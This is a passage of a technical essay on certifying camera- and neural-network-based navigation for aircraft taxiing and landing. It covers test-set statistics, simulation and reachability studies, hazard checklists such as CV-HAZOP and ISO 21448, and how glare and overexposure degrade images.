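The 3/*n* rule assumes that the test hours are a fair sample of the hours in service. In *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) say that, to meet this assumption, developers should list the conditions the system will meet, such as location, weather and time of day, and how often each will occur. The final test set should cover all of these conditions, ideally in realistic proportions. Its images should come from different flights than the training images, and preferably an independent party should collect them.

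The separate flights matter because neighbouring images are so alike. If developers shuffled all their images and set aside a tenth for testing, nearly every test image would have a near-duplicate in the training data, and the network could score well by memorising. Durand and colleagues therefore never divide a landing between training and testing. Their test set has 3,488 real images from nine flights. If the network found the runway in all of them, counting each image as an independent trial would give a 95% bound on its error rate of about 0.09% per image, while counting each flight as one trial would give a bound of 28% per flight. The appropriate bound is somewhere between these figures, and much closer to the second for errors that last a whole approach.

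They also train the network on every runway it will use, including those at 65 airports that Xwing's airline serves, and call this "healthy" overfitting. This is sensible because the network doesn't need to recognise runways the aircraft will never visit. But the evidence then covers only those airports. A taxiing system would have the same problem on a smaller scale whenever an airport moved its signs or dug up a taxiway.

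The more often developers reuse a test set, the less a pass shows that a network is adequate. If they test 20 inadequate networks on it and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Durand and colleagues propose that a separate team hold the test images and tell developers only the general character of any failures, so that nobody can train on the exact images the network got wrong.

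Rare conditions call for a different kind of test set. Instead of waiting for low sun to turn up, engineers can collect extra data in it and then weight each condition by how often it occurs:

overall rate = sum of (share of operating time × failure rate in that condition)

If low sun makes up 1% of taxiing time and is given half of the 10⁻⁴ allowance, the failure rate in low sun may be 5 × 10⁻³ per hour, which takes 600 hours without a failure to support. Ordinary taxiing would take 60,000 hours to include that much low sun. However, the other 99% of the time has to stay within the other half of the allowance, and supporting that still takes about 60,000 hours. Stratified testing is therefore a very good way to find weak spots, but it does not reduce the total testing time unless the applicant has some other reason to trust the algorithm in easy conditions.

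Setting separate limits for specific situations also makes poor performance harder to hide. A network that fails badly in low sun could pass an overall test, but not one with a separate limit for low sun. Gariel and colleagues want limits on missed and false detections both overall and in specific situations, and would allow worse results only where the situation is rare and less dangerous. Separate limits also fit the FAA's usual probability of 1 better than an average does.

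### Simulation

Engineers can simulate as many conditions, such as sunsets, as they want. Durand and colleagues use a method called Bayesian safety validation to choose which ones to run. The software picks a point in the operating domain, such as a particular distance from the runway and glide path, and runs the detector on a simulated image from there. It uses the results so far to build an approximate model of where the detector fails, which takes little compute to run. It then uses this model to choose further points that help locate the boundary between success and failure. Finally, it weights the predicted failures by how often aircraft are expected to be at each point.

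Their example varies only distance and glide-path angle. They deliberately stopped it after 33 rounds to show what an applicant should do with a bad result. The estimate was 5.8 × 10⁻³, or 58 times the target. One remedy they suggest is to use the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway, where they say it would meet the 10⁻⁴ target. Under their assumptions about where images come from, this would cut the operating domain by about 18%. A taxiing system could similarly stop relying on its cameras when heading into a low sun, if the airline could accept the delays.

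The estimate depends on assumptions about how often each condition occurs, how closely the simulated pictures match real ones, and how smoothly the detector's performance varies between the tested points. The last assumption is the most doubtful for a neural network. Gariel and colleagues, who also worked at Xwing, warn that a network's output can change suddenly between nearly identical images. Thirty-three points, or even 3,300, could miss a small region where the detector fails. Durand and colleagues recommend flight tests to validate both the simulator and the predicted boundary. Those tests can reveal problems with the simulator, but they are far too few to confirm a rate of 10⁻⁴ on their own.

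### Mathematical bounds

Some researchers hope to learn more by modelling a network's confidence scores than by counting its failures. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), by Levy and Perl, describes a method called RoMA, which makes many small random changes to one picture and records, for each one, the network's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer. If those scores follow a bell curve, perhaps after a mathematical transformation, the curve gives the chance that a random change would cause a mistake. A second tool, gRoMA, averages the result over many pictures in a category and adds a margin for sampling error. Levy and Perl call the result an "auditable upper bound on the system's true failure rate".

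That is too generous, because the average includes only pictures that the network already classifies correctly and so leaves out the mistakes it makes without added noise. Small random changes also don't represent glare well. The method depends on the far tail of the bell curve, since a probability of 10⁻⁴ lies 3.7 standard deviations from the mean and 10⁻⁷ lies 5.2. The curve can fit a few thousand samples well near the mean, but almost none of them fall in the tail to test its shape there. RoMA came within 1% of exact calculations on small collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons, and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. That is impressive for networks of that size, but a network that processes airport scenes is many thousands of times larger.

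The sampling margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is also the simplest generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse a network can do on new data than on the data in hand. For *n* independent test pictures, the true error rate exceeds the measured one by at most

√(1.5/*n*)

with 95% confidence. For the 3,488 runway images, the margin is about 2 percentage points, even if all of them are independent. Shrinking it to 10⁻⁴ would take 150 million independent pictures. The 3/*n* rule needs only 30,000 because it applies when there are no failures at all, while Hoeffding's inequality holds for any measured rate.

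Other bounds use the training data, which developers have more of. But the network was fitted to those images, so the bound must cover every network training could have produced. In the simplest version, a network with a million 16-bit weights and the 28,442 training images in the runway project gives a margin of about 14, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. Researchers have found much tighter bounds, but even a guaranteed error rate of 1% per image would allow 720 wrong images an hour.

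Every such guarantee also requires the images in service to come from the same distribution as those used in development. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, call this an essential prerequisite and want a monitor to check for it in flight. Showing it in advance is largely left to the applicant. EASA requires developers to define the operating domain and choose their data accordingly, but Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that no regulatory guidelines yet cover the tools and methods for doing so. Dalla Corte (2026), in *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a thesis written with Leonardo Helicopters, measures how often a network's error exceeds a set threshold, but leaves converting this rate to a probability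 per flight hour for future work.

Data from aircraft in service may eventually provide the evidence that testing can't. For new kinds of systems without enough data, the FAA lets applicants build in extra caution at first and relax it as aircraft in service provide evidence. A vision system could run on airliners for years without steering them, while engineers compared its output with the aircraft's true position. If 1,000 aircraft each taxied for an hour a day, they would collect 30,000 hours in a month, enough to support the target for one channel, but they would need 82 years to collect 30 million hours.

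## Finding the ways an algorithm can fail with nothing broken

Engineers can set a separate limit for low sun only if someone has thought of that condition. Before collecting test images, an applicant therefore needs a list of the conditions that cause each algorithm to fail and how its output goes wrong in each. Boniol and colleagues call for such a list, and describe identifying the conditions and identifying the resulting errors as new tasks in aeronautical safety assessment.

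### Inside the odometer

The odometer's first step, matching details between images, needs sharp, high-contrast details that look like nothing else nearby. Boniol and colleagues list the circumstances that take them away:

- Blank surfaces, such as fresh snow or a plain hangar wall, have no details to find, and repetitive ones have many that look the same. Highlights on glass or standing water shift as the camera moves.
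- Dim light lowers the contrast, and a floodlight creates unstable contrasts between lit areas and shadows.
- Smoke, haze, rain and snow hide details or weaken them.
- An aircraft that rolls out of a dark hangar needs new aperture, shutter and gain settings at once.
- Fast movement blurs the image. A shorter shutter time reduces the blur but adds noise, and a sharp turn carries many of the tracked points out of view.

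Most of these leave the odometer with too few points, which the software can detect by counting them. Repetition is worse because it can leave plenty of points, all of them wrong. Suppose the cameras face a terminal 50 metres away, clad in identical vertical slats 25 centimetres apart. With the cameras described earlier, each slat should shift by 10 pixels between the two images, and neighbouring slats are 5 pixels apart. If the software matches every slat to its neighbour, the measured shift becomes 15 pixels and the wall seems to be 33 metres away. The odometer then reports two metres for every three the aircraft moves. RANSAC discards points that disagree with the majority, so it can't correct this error, because the wrong points all agree.

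The next step, triangulation, turns each matched pair into a point in space. The lines of sight from the two cameras should cross at that point, but small matching and calibration errors make them miss each other, so the software estimates the point that best fits both lines. The error in its position grows roughly with the square of the distance. An error of half a pixel can move a point by about 10 centimetres at a distance of 10 metres, 2.6 metres at 50 metres, and 50 metres at 200 metres. A twist of just 0.03 degrees between the two cameras is enough to change every shift by half a pixel. This is a problem at airfields, where most of what a camera sees is far away.

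The last step calculates the camera's position and orientation by gradually improving a rough guess, so a bad guess can lead to a wrong answer. If the points all lie in one plane, such as the surface of an apron, more than one position may fit them. Boniol and colleagues think engineers can usually handle this, because tests exist for choosing the right solution.

Wrong matches are harder to deal with. If 99 points indicate a movement of 1 metre and one bad match indicates 51 metres, a simple average gives 1.5 metres. Engineers can give less weight to points that fit badly, but this stops working when a large share of the matches are wrong, which is common. RANSAC copes better, though its chance of failure depends on the scene. When half of the matches are wrong, 200 samples of three points almost always include a good one. If heavy rain pushed the share of wrong matches to 80%, the chance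 that every sample contained a bad match would be

(1 − 0.2³)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.2

or one image in five. Restoring the original level would take about 3,300 samples, and the software has a twentieth of a second for each image. So an unlucky draw, which looked like a purely internal hazard, belongs on the list together with the weather that makes it likely.

### When the error grows and the reported uncertainty does not

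An odometer is inconsistent when its real error is larger than its covariance matrix predicts. Passing buses can cause this for a few seconds. Boniol and colleagues describe a more troublesome kind of inconsistency that comes from the mathematics itself, where the error can keep growing while the covariance stays low.

This happens because distance is not proportional to the shift in pixels. Suppose a point 50 metres away has a shift of 10 pixels. Random errors of one pixel in either direction average to zero, but the calculated distances are 45.5 and 55.6 metres. Their average is 50.5 metres, a bias of half a metre. The usual covariance calculation treats the curve of distance against shift as a straight line, on which the two errors would cancel, so it predicts no bias.

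A small bias eventually overtakes a larger random error. Suppose each new map, built once a second, adds a bias of 1 centimetre and a random error of 2 centimetres. After ten minutes without a landmark, the bias amounts to 6 metres. The random error grows only with the square root of the number of maps, so it has reached about half a metre, which the odometer reports as its uncertainty. When the interpreter recognises a sign, the sign's position and the odometer's disagree by twelve times the reported uncertainty. Navigation software often discards measurements that look implausible, so it might discard the sign and keep the wrong position.

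Boniol and colleagues consider consistency very difficult to assess for visual odometers, partly because the statistical models leave out wrong matches. A designer can avoid some of this problem by choosing a simpler algorithm, as García Crespillo, Zhu and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center did for drones and air taxis in *Vertiport Navigation Requirements and Multisensor Architecture Considerations for Urban Air Mobility* (2023). Their software detects markers painted at surveyed positions and calculates a new position from each camera image alone, so errors do not build up. They knew of no standard for certifying this kind of visual navigation, and wanted a method whose remaining errors engineers could measure. However, someone has to paint and survey the markers, and the system only works where they are in view.

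### Inside the interpreter

Engineers cannot examine a neural network in the same way, because they can rarely say what any one layer is for. They have to start from its input images and outputs instead.

Some pictures show things that were missing from the training data, such as a snow blower at an airport where the developers collected images only in summer. The network may overlook the snow blower or give it the wrong name, and the confidence score may not reveal the mistake. Many networks convert their raw scores into percentages that add up to 100 over the categories they know. If the raw scores for truck, person and sign are 6, 2 and 1, the standard formula gives

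e⁶ / (e⁶ + e² + e¹) ≈ 98%

for truck. This means that the object looks much more like a truck than like a person or a sign. It does not mean that there is a 98% chance of a truck.

Whether a misidentification matters depends on how the aircraft uses it. If the interpreter labels a snow blower as a truck, an aircraft that brakes for trucks will still avoid hitting it. But if the interpreter mistakes an advertising panel for a taxiway sign, the localisation software may use the panel to change a correct position to a wrong one.

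Other pictures are ambiguous. A dark shape in fog could be one parked aircraft or two, and the image may not contain enough information to tell which. More training pictures can help with unfamiliar objects, but they cannot restore details the fog has hidden. For these scenes, the only good output is a low confidence score.

Thys and colleagues propose a way to include such errors in a fault tree. In their design for a camera that guides an aircraft to a runway, poor light, blur and reflections mostly add noise, which the navigation software accounts for. The dangerous errors are biases, when the software may pick out a feature that does not belong to the intended runway or match the right feature to the wrong coordinates. They count both as failures of the observation, outside the aircraft, much as navigation engineers treat a faulty satellite signal. The fault tree can then include these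 errors even when no equipment is broken, but it still needs a failure rate. They assume 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ per approach, slightly more than the 10⁻⁴ suggested in earlier research, and acknowledge that the true rate is hard to measure because cameras lack satellite navigation's decades of service experience.

### A checklist borrowed from the chemical industry

An engineer who goes through an algorithm step by step will mostly find weaknesses that specialists already know about. Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to help people think beyond the familiar cases. A team divides a plant into parts, lists the parameters of each part, such as flow or temperature, and combines every parameter with standard guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse". For each combination, such as "no flow", the team asks what it could mean and what would happen next.

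Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied the method to computer vision in *CV-HAZOP*. They could not check every possible image, since even a 640 by 480 greyscale image has about 10⁷³⁹⁸¹¹ versions. They instead followed the light from its source through the air to the objects, and then into the lens, the sensor and the algorithm. They counted anything that loses information on the way as a hazard. Their model has seven locations with 52 parameters in total, and pairing each parameter with each of 17 guide words gives 884 combinations. After a year, with at least three of them covering each location, they had 947 entries, more than the number of combinations because some combinations have several meanings.

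The entries are general, so an applicant has to work out what each one means for a particular aircraft. The first three columns below come from the checklist, and the last two apply it to the taxiing system.

| Location and parameter | Guide word | Hazard | On a taxiway | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object, texture | No | No reliable matches between images | Fresh snow covers the apron | The odometer runs short of points |
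| Objects, positions | Spatial periodic | Algorithm confuses individual objects | Identical edge lights stand at equal distances | The position is off by one or more spacings |
| Objects, reflectance | Close | Algorithm takes a mirrored scene for real | A glass terminal front reflects the taxiway | The interpreter reports an aircraft that isn't there |

Snow would probably just stop the aircraft, if the odometer reports a large error when it has few points. The edge lights are more dangerous because at night they may be the sharpest details in view, and a match to the wrong light looks as good as a match to the right one. The reflected aircraft might cause an unnecessary stop.

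Zendel and colleagues then checked three datasets for testing stereo vision. They set aside 552 entries that did not apply to stereo vision and 106 that they could not judge from the images, which left 289. The two sets of indoor scenes contained 34 and 57 of these hazards. KITTI, a popular set of street scenes recorded from a car, contained 76, or about a quarter. Many effects of multiple light sources, the air and the sensor appeared in none of the three. An algorithm could therefore score very well on all three datasets without being tested on most of the hazards on the list.

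In the areas that the experts had marked as containing hazards, six stereo algorithms had error rates between 1.05 and 2.23 times those for the whole image. The KITTI figures are the least reliable, because its true distances came from a laser scanner, which also fails on reflections, transparent objects and very dark surfaces. Only 37% of the pixels in the marked areas had a true distance to compare with. An applicant who records reference data at an airport should expect the same gaps in scenes with these hazards, where the reference data matters most.

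Different analysts also read the general entries differently. To reduce this problem, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues wrote a shorter list for stereo vision in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (2017), with 117 entries that specify exactly what a test image must show. They found 48 of the entries across five families of datasets and 50 in none of them. They left out the other 19 because of disagreements or missing reference data. Several of the missing cases could easily occur on an aircraft, such as dried mud on one lens or one camera slightly out of focus.

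They also separate border cases, where the algorithm should still give a useful answer, from negative cases, where it should fail in a defined way, for example by marking part of the image as invalid. The same distinction is necessary for the ONERA targets because they apply only to undetected errors. For a negative case, the applicant has to show that the confidence drops when the answer becomes useless.

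The checklist can also be used to test a claim that two sensors are independent. In *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis*, Zendel, Huemer and colleagues (2023) linked 136 lidar hazards to stereo camera hazards, then looked for driving scenes in which both sensors had trouble. Software had flagged 639 images for airborne particles, often spray from wet roads, and 181 of these came with severely degraded lidar data. Of 2,691 images flagged for overexposure, only 4 did, although many of the 2,691 showed just a bright sky, where a lidar has nothing to measure. On this evidence, adding a lidar would help much more in bright sun than in spray.

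Guide words do not find everything. Boniol and colleagues point out that CV-HAZOP does not fully describe how a scene changes over time or how a moving vehicle interacts with it. This gap matters for the passing buses, because each image of them is clear on its own. Another method, Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis, is used to look for encounters outside the vehicle's intended mission. For a taxiing aircraft, these might include a loose baggage cart or a deer.

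### The automotive standard

Car makers had a similar gap in their rules. Their functional safety standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, so it does not deal with a camera that misreads the road without malfunctioning. ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality*, published in 2022, covers this kind of failure.

The standard attributes such hazards to a design weakness, called a functional insufficiency, combined with a circumstance that exposes it, called a triggering condition. The insufficiency can be a gap in the specification or a limit on performance, such as a detector that works poorly on backlit vehicles. For that detector, a dark truck in front of a low sun is a triggering condition. In the case of the buses, the specification omitted the fact that the aircraft would wait beside traffic, and the buses trigger the error.

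ISO 21448 also divides scenarios into four groups by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers reduce the known hazardous group by improving the design or restricting the system's use. They search for unknown hazardous scenarios through analysis, simulation and long drives until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

An aircraft applicant could borrow most of this. Pairing each weakness with its triggers is a good way to organize the hazard list, and it makes "the algorithm might be wrong" specific enough to analyze. The search may be easier at an airport than on public roads, because airports are mapped, access is controlled and drivers are trained. The standard excludes deliberate attacks, as do the FAA's definitions.

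The acceptance criteria in ISO 21448 are harder to apply to aircraft. The standard requires the absence of unreasonable risk and leaves the developer to choose and defend a numerical target. Under section 25.1309, the severity of the outcome sets the target. A car developer may also set a test target that accounts for how rarely a triggering condition occurs, an allowance the FAA seldom makes. Car makers can rely on a driver to take over in some systems, or on the car to pull over. A taxiing aircraft can usually stop, though not safely on an active runway, and an aircraft about to land has no equivalent option. An applicant who used ISO 21448 would still have to persuade the authority that the results satisfy the aviation rules.

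### Images that steer the aircraft off the runway

None of these lists shows which errors would endanger the aircraft. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) traces one chain of events in which an aircraft taxis at 25 knots along a wet runway at dusk, in poor visibility, and something obscures the centreline markings. The aircraft moves further from the centreline than it should and, if nothing corrects this, runs off the side of the runway. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) instead starts from the requirement to follow the centreline and derives limits on how wrong the network may be.

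Closed-loop studies test the whole chain by running the network and the steering together, so that each steering command changes the next image. Several use TaxiNet, a network for following the centreline that belongs to an experimental Boeing system. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, simulate a Cessna Caravan moving at 5 metres per second, with a camera on its right wing. The network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its heading is off. The steering then follows a simple rule:

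turn rate = tan(−0.74 × offset − 0.44 × heading error)

The offset is in metres, the heading error and the bracket as a whole are in degrees, and the turn rate is in radians per second. Positive values mean to the right. At the example airport, the aircraft has left the runway once it is 10 metres from the centreline.

The rule makes it possible to compare errors by their consequences. Suppose the network always estimates that the aircraft is 5 metres further right than it is. The steering corrects for this false offset, and the aircraft settles 5 metres to the left of the centreline, still on the runway. Now suppose the aircraft is already 9.5 metres to the right of the centreline and pointing 10 degrees outward. With correct estimates, it reaches about 9.9 metres before turning back. If the network estimates that it is 3 metres closer to the centreline than it is, the aircraft turns more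 gently, crosses the 10-metre limit and leaves the runway, even though this error is smaller.

Chakraborty and colleagues find the dangerous cases by calculating every starting position and heading from which the network and the steering together would take the aircraft off the runway. This set is called a backward reachable tube, and the images the camera takes from those states are the ones to study. An earlier study using this method, *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022), found a cluster of these states near the runway edge. When the aircraft is there and faces away from the centreline, little of the runway remains in the picture and the network's estimates go wrong. Someone listing bad weather and difficult lighting could easily miss this hazard, because the picture may be sharp and well lit.

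The earlier study calculated the set on a grid, which quickly requires too much computation as researchers add variables. The 2024 version trains a second neural network to approximate the set, and covers morning, evening and night under clear and overcast skies. Chakraborty and colleagues also found that a detector trained on these closed-loop failures worked better than detectors based on the size of the network's error or on its uncertainty.

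*Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (2023) describes a program that simulates landings from many starting points and looks for any that break a formal requirement. It found starting points from which the vision algorithm gave no reasonable output. This is good evidence of a problem, but a search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence of safety, since it can easily miss rare failures. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) instead treats TaxiNet's errors as random and calculates the probability that the aircraft eventually leaves the taxiway or turns too far. This is closer to what a safety assessment needs, but the model is a Markov chain, in which the next step depends only on the current state. Unless that state includes the glare or fog, the model will not account for errors that persist from one image to the next, and it may understate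 the risk.

The main weakness of the reachability and falsification studies is their simulated images. These cover six combinations of time of day and cloud cover but leave out rain, snow and worn markings, and a real camera may fail where the simulated one does not. The methods do not yet show that the algorithm is safe on the remaining images, but an applicant could use them to decide which hazards to examine in flight or taxi tests and to set tighter accuracy limits near the runway edge.

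### Judging whether the list is complete

No authority has a formula for deciding when a hazard list is long enough. The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat et al., 2024), written to inform the FAA and industry, describes the kinds of evidence an applicant should provide about the operating domain, the data and the network. It does not specify how much evidence would be sufficient.

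An authority can at least check the process by asking whether the team examined every module and every guide word, who took part, and which entries they dismissed and why. It can also ask for test images of every remaining hazard. Each hazard needs more than one image, and Zendel and colleagues recommend a series of increasing difficulty to show where the algorithm starts to fail. Combinations are a further problem, because low sun on wet concrete, for example, may be much worse than either alone, and a list of 117 hazards has 6,786 possible pairs.

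Some of what is missing can be estimated. Suppose that two teams work separately, one finds 80 hazards, the other finds 75, and 60 appear on both lists. If the teams were truly independent, the total would be about

80 × 75 / 60 = 100

Together they have found 95, so about five are missing. But teams with the same training and checklist tend to overlook the same things, so the true number is probably higher.

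Trials provide a better check because they can reveal failures that engineers did not anticipate. Engineers can sort every wrong output by its cause and count the causes that have appeared only once. Under a standard estimate by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, the share of wrong outputs with such a cause is roughly the chance that the next wrong output will have a new cause. If 20,000 hours of taxiing produced 200 wrong outputs, and six of them had a cause that appeared only once, that chance would be 3%. With one wrong output every 100 hours, new kinds would appear at a rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. If a third of those went undetected, they would use up the odometer's entire allowance of 10⁻⁴, before counting any hazard already on the list. An authority could then reasonably ask for more trials or approve the system only for a narrower set of conditions.

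## Overexposed images

A hazard list for an aircraft camera will certainly include low sun. Engineers can calculate fairly precisely what too much light does to a sensor, but predicting what an algorithm will do with the resulting image is much harder.

### How a picture loses detail

Each pixel of a sensor turns light into electric charge and collects it in a well during the exposure. The sensor then measures the charge and converts it to a number, from 0 to 4,095 on a 12-bit sensor. If the well fills before the exposure ends, the pixel saturates, or clips, and its reading stays at 4,095 however much more light arrives.

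Suppose a sunlit truck would give a reading of 5,000 and the concrete behind it 6,000. Both are recorded as the maximum, 4,095. Software can darken the picture afterwards by halving every value, but both then read about 2,047, so the outline of the truck is still missing.

Clipping also destroys colour information. A red lamp bright enough to fill the green and blue pixels as well as the red ones appears white in the image. Many runways have a row of lamps that look red to a pilot who is too low and white to one who is too high, so an algorithm that mistook clipped red lamps for white ones could make an aircraft descend when it is already too low.

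Some software fills in the clipped parts of an image. *Learning to reconstruct from saturated data* (2026) describes a method that keeps the unclipped pixels and uses a neural network to estimate the clipped ones. A method in *HDR-Polar1K* (2026), for sensors with polarising filters, could handle images in which 30% of the readings were clipped, but got worse where large areas clipped behind every filter, because it relies on unclipped neighbours. These estimates draw on what similar images usually contain. If the missing area is a stretch of taxiway, the software could fill it with empty taxiway, the most likely content, and remove a truck from the image without any sign of an error. Leaving the area white would be safer, because a monitor could detect it.

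### More range than a sensor has

Dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and dimmest light a camera can record in one picture. Engineers give it in decibels:

range = 20 × log₁₀(brightest / dimmest)

An ideal 12-bit linear sensor, with 4,096 levels, has a dynamic range of about 72 dB. The Ocean Optics Book, an online reference work, gives the brightness of a high sun's disk, seen from the ground, as 10⁹ candelas per square metre (cd/m²), and that of sunlit snow as 10⁴. The ratio is 100,000, or 100 dB. Asphalt reflects perhaps a tenth as much light as snow, so an image containing both the sun and a runway spans about 120 dB. A low sun is dimmer, but its light also strikes the runway at a slant, so the runway is dimmer too.

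A 12-bit sensor cannot cover the range of brightness from the asphalt to the sun in a single exposure. An exposure that gives the asphalt a reading of 400 clips everything brighter than sunlit snow, and one short enough to keep the sun from clipping gives the asphalt a reading of zero.

Losing the sun itself would not matter, because its disk is small. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels it covers about 67 pixels. The trouble is that every lens scatters some light. If the lens spreads 1% of the sun's light evenly over a million-pixel picture, it adds

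67 × 10⁹ × 0.01 / 10⁶ = 670 cd/m²

to every pixel. Paint at 3,000 cd/m² on asphalt at 1,000 normally has a contrast of 3 to 1, and this veil reduces it to 2.2 to 1. Real scatter is stronger near the sun, where the veil can clip the picture on its own. An aircraft landing towards a low sun has the runway in just that part of the view.

A camera's advertised range can also mislead. Kim, Quek and Wienold, in *Performance Investigation of Cameras Using HDR Sensors for Daylight Glare Evaluations*, tested high-dynamic-range cameras in indoor glare. One had a usable range well below its specification, though its readings were within about 10% of those from reference instruments up to 30,000 cd/m². That limit is three times the brightness of sunlit snow but a tiny fraction of the sun's brightness. According to Image Engineering's *IE's 30th Anniversary*, the automotive standard IEEE P2020 uses a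 more demanding measure, the contrast-to-noise ratio, to find the brightest and darkest scenes in which a camera still works properly. An aircraft applicant could reasonably ask suppliers for this measurement.

### Where the light comes from

Standing water can reflect sunlight into the camera even when the sun is outside the picture. The sun's reflection appears in the water when the sun is as far above the horizon as the camera's line of sight to the water is below it. On a typical approach, the line of sight to the runway is about 3 degrees below the horizon, so light from a sun 3 degrees up can reflect straight into the camera. For a taxiing aircraft with its camera 3 metres above the ground, the line of sight to a puddle 20 metres ahead is about 8.5 degrees below the horizon, so the problem occurs when the sun is about 8.5 degrees up. Water reflects about 40% of the light at that angle,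 which is still far more than the sensor can record.

Solar panels installed at airports can also reflect the sun. For this reason, *Evaluation of Glare as a Hazard for General Aviation Pilots* (Rogers, Ho and colleagues, 2015), an FAA simulator study, had pilots fly approaches with simulated glare and rate how much it impaired them. A camera on the same approach would receive the same light.

Night scenes can span an even wider range than day scenes. A frosted 60-watt bulb has a brightness of 10⁵ cd/m², about 12 million times that of asphalt under a full moon, a range of some 140 dB. Approach lights are designed to be seen from miles away, so one exposure can clip the lamps and leave the pavement between them black. *NightIQA* (2026), a set of test questions about the quality of night photographs, distinguishes clipping at the lamp heads from noise in the dark sky in one street scene. Clipping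 may do little harm to an algorithm that only needs the lamps' positions, since the centre of a white blob is easy to find. But neighbouring lamps can merge into one blob, and a vehicle parked between them may not show up.

A laser needs much less power to overwhelm a camera at night than by day, because the camera is set for the dark. The lens concentrates the beam onto a few pixels and scatters part of it over the rest. The beam could come from an attacker or, by accident, from an outdoor light show.

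The last cause is the camera's exposure control, which needs time to react. Suppose an aircraft leaves a hangar lit at 200 lux for an apron in full sun at 100,000 lux, so the exposure must fall by a factor of 500. If the software shortens the exposure by a tenth with each picture, that takes 59 pictures, or about three seconds at 20 pictures a second. At 5 metres per second, the aircraft moves about 15 metres in that time. A faster controller would recover sooner, but it would also change the brightness of the whole picture whenever a shiny vehicle drove past.

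### A saturated picture and a damaged camera

A saturated pixel recovers when the light goes away, but a strong laser can burn pixels permanently. A technician can find burned pixels by covering the lens and looking for pixels that still read white. This damage is an ordinary hardware failure with a rate that engineers can estimate, and replacing the camera fixes it. Replacing the camera does not fix saturation, because a new one of the same type would saturate in the same light.

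Thys and colleagues make the same distinction for their runway camera. They classify poor light and reflections as environmental conditions, and lens defects and failed imaging elements as aircraft failures. In analyzing the aircraft, they assume that a measurement is correct if neither the sensor nor the processing has failed. This assumption is workable as long as the environmental analysis accounts for every wrong measurement that glare can cause. In that analysis, they suppose that weather prevents any measurement on one approach in 20, which is much easier to manage than a wrong measurement.

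Dirt blurs the distinction between failures with and without a hardware fault. A film of dust that raises the scatter from 1% to 5% would increase the veil of scattered light to about 3,350 cd/m² and cut the contrast of the runway paint to less than 1.5 to 1. Under cloud the same film might have no visible effect, so a mechanic who checked the picture then could pass the camera, and the fault would appear only with the sun in view.

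Manufacturers test airborne equipment to DO-160, the standard set of environmental test procedures, but none of these involves pointing a bright light at a lens and measuring the picture. The procedures cover conditions such as heat, cold, altitude, humidity, vibration, water, dust, power interruptions, radio interference, lightning and icing. A laboratory exposes the camera to each condition and checks that it still meets its own performance specification. The radio tests do not cover visible light, because they stop at 18 gigahertz and visible light has a frequency nearly 30,000 times higher.

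A camera that has passed environmental tests is less likely to have its mount crack or to reset during a lightning strike. But its specification usually covers things like resolution and frame rate, so a camera that delivers 20 pure white pictures a second at full resolution meets it. The laboratory can also run the tests without connecting the vision algorithm. An applicant therefore has to add optical tests of the camera, then separately test the algorithm on the pictures the camera produces.

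### Light and runway images

The most detailed figures on lighting come from an FAA-sponsored study, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026). It reports results for five versions of a small network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the runway centreline and its heading error. Four were each trained on about 45,000 images from a single lighting condition, and the fifth was trained on all of these images. The table gives each version's loss on images it had not trained on. The loss combines the squared errors in position and heading, so lower is better.

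| Trained on | Afternoon | Morning | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon | 3.27 | 3.91 | 3.27 | 68.90 |
| Morning | 4.74 | 2.32 | 2.94 | 103.40 |
| Overcast | 3.88 | 2.62 | 1.17 | 78.47 |
| Night | 71.08 | 69.61 | 58.09 | 21.59 |
| All four | 3.73 | 3.23 | 2.73 | 15.74 |

The loss of the network trained on afternoon images is about 21 times as high at night. Training on all four conditions helps a great deal, but the loss at night is still about five times the daytime loss. If the whole loss were a position error in metres, the typical error would rise from about 1.8 metres by day to 4 metres at night. The network trained only on night images did worse at night than the one trained on all four conditions, so collecting more night images may not be enough.

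These results concern darkness, not overexposure, and all the images came from the X-Plane flight simulator. They do show that a network can fail badly in lighting it was not trained on. The developers' image preprocessing also suggests a weakness to glare. They divided each picture into 128 boxes of 256 pixels and kept only the average of the 16 brightest pixels in each box, so a reflection that clipped 16 pixels in a box would make the whole box white.

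*Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) directly tests the effect of glare on a simulated automatic landing, in which a network finds key points on the runway and software calculates the aircraft's position from them. The researchers varied the general brightness and the angle of the sun, and a search program removed the lighting conditions in which it could not show that the aircraft would stay inside its approach corridor. Surprisingly, it removed some conditions with close to normal general brightness, because with the sun at 14 to 23 degrees to the runway, glare made the runway too bright for the network to find its key points. At about half the normal brightness, sun from the same angles helped by making up for the missing light.

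The researchers then ran 30 landings in the remaining conditions, and all stayed in the corridor. Eight of ten landings in the removed conditions left it. The removed conditions included darkness as well as glare, so not all eight failures are evidence about overexposure. But the result shows that a sun angle can be safe at one brightness and dangerous at another, which an engineer testing one factor at a time would miss.

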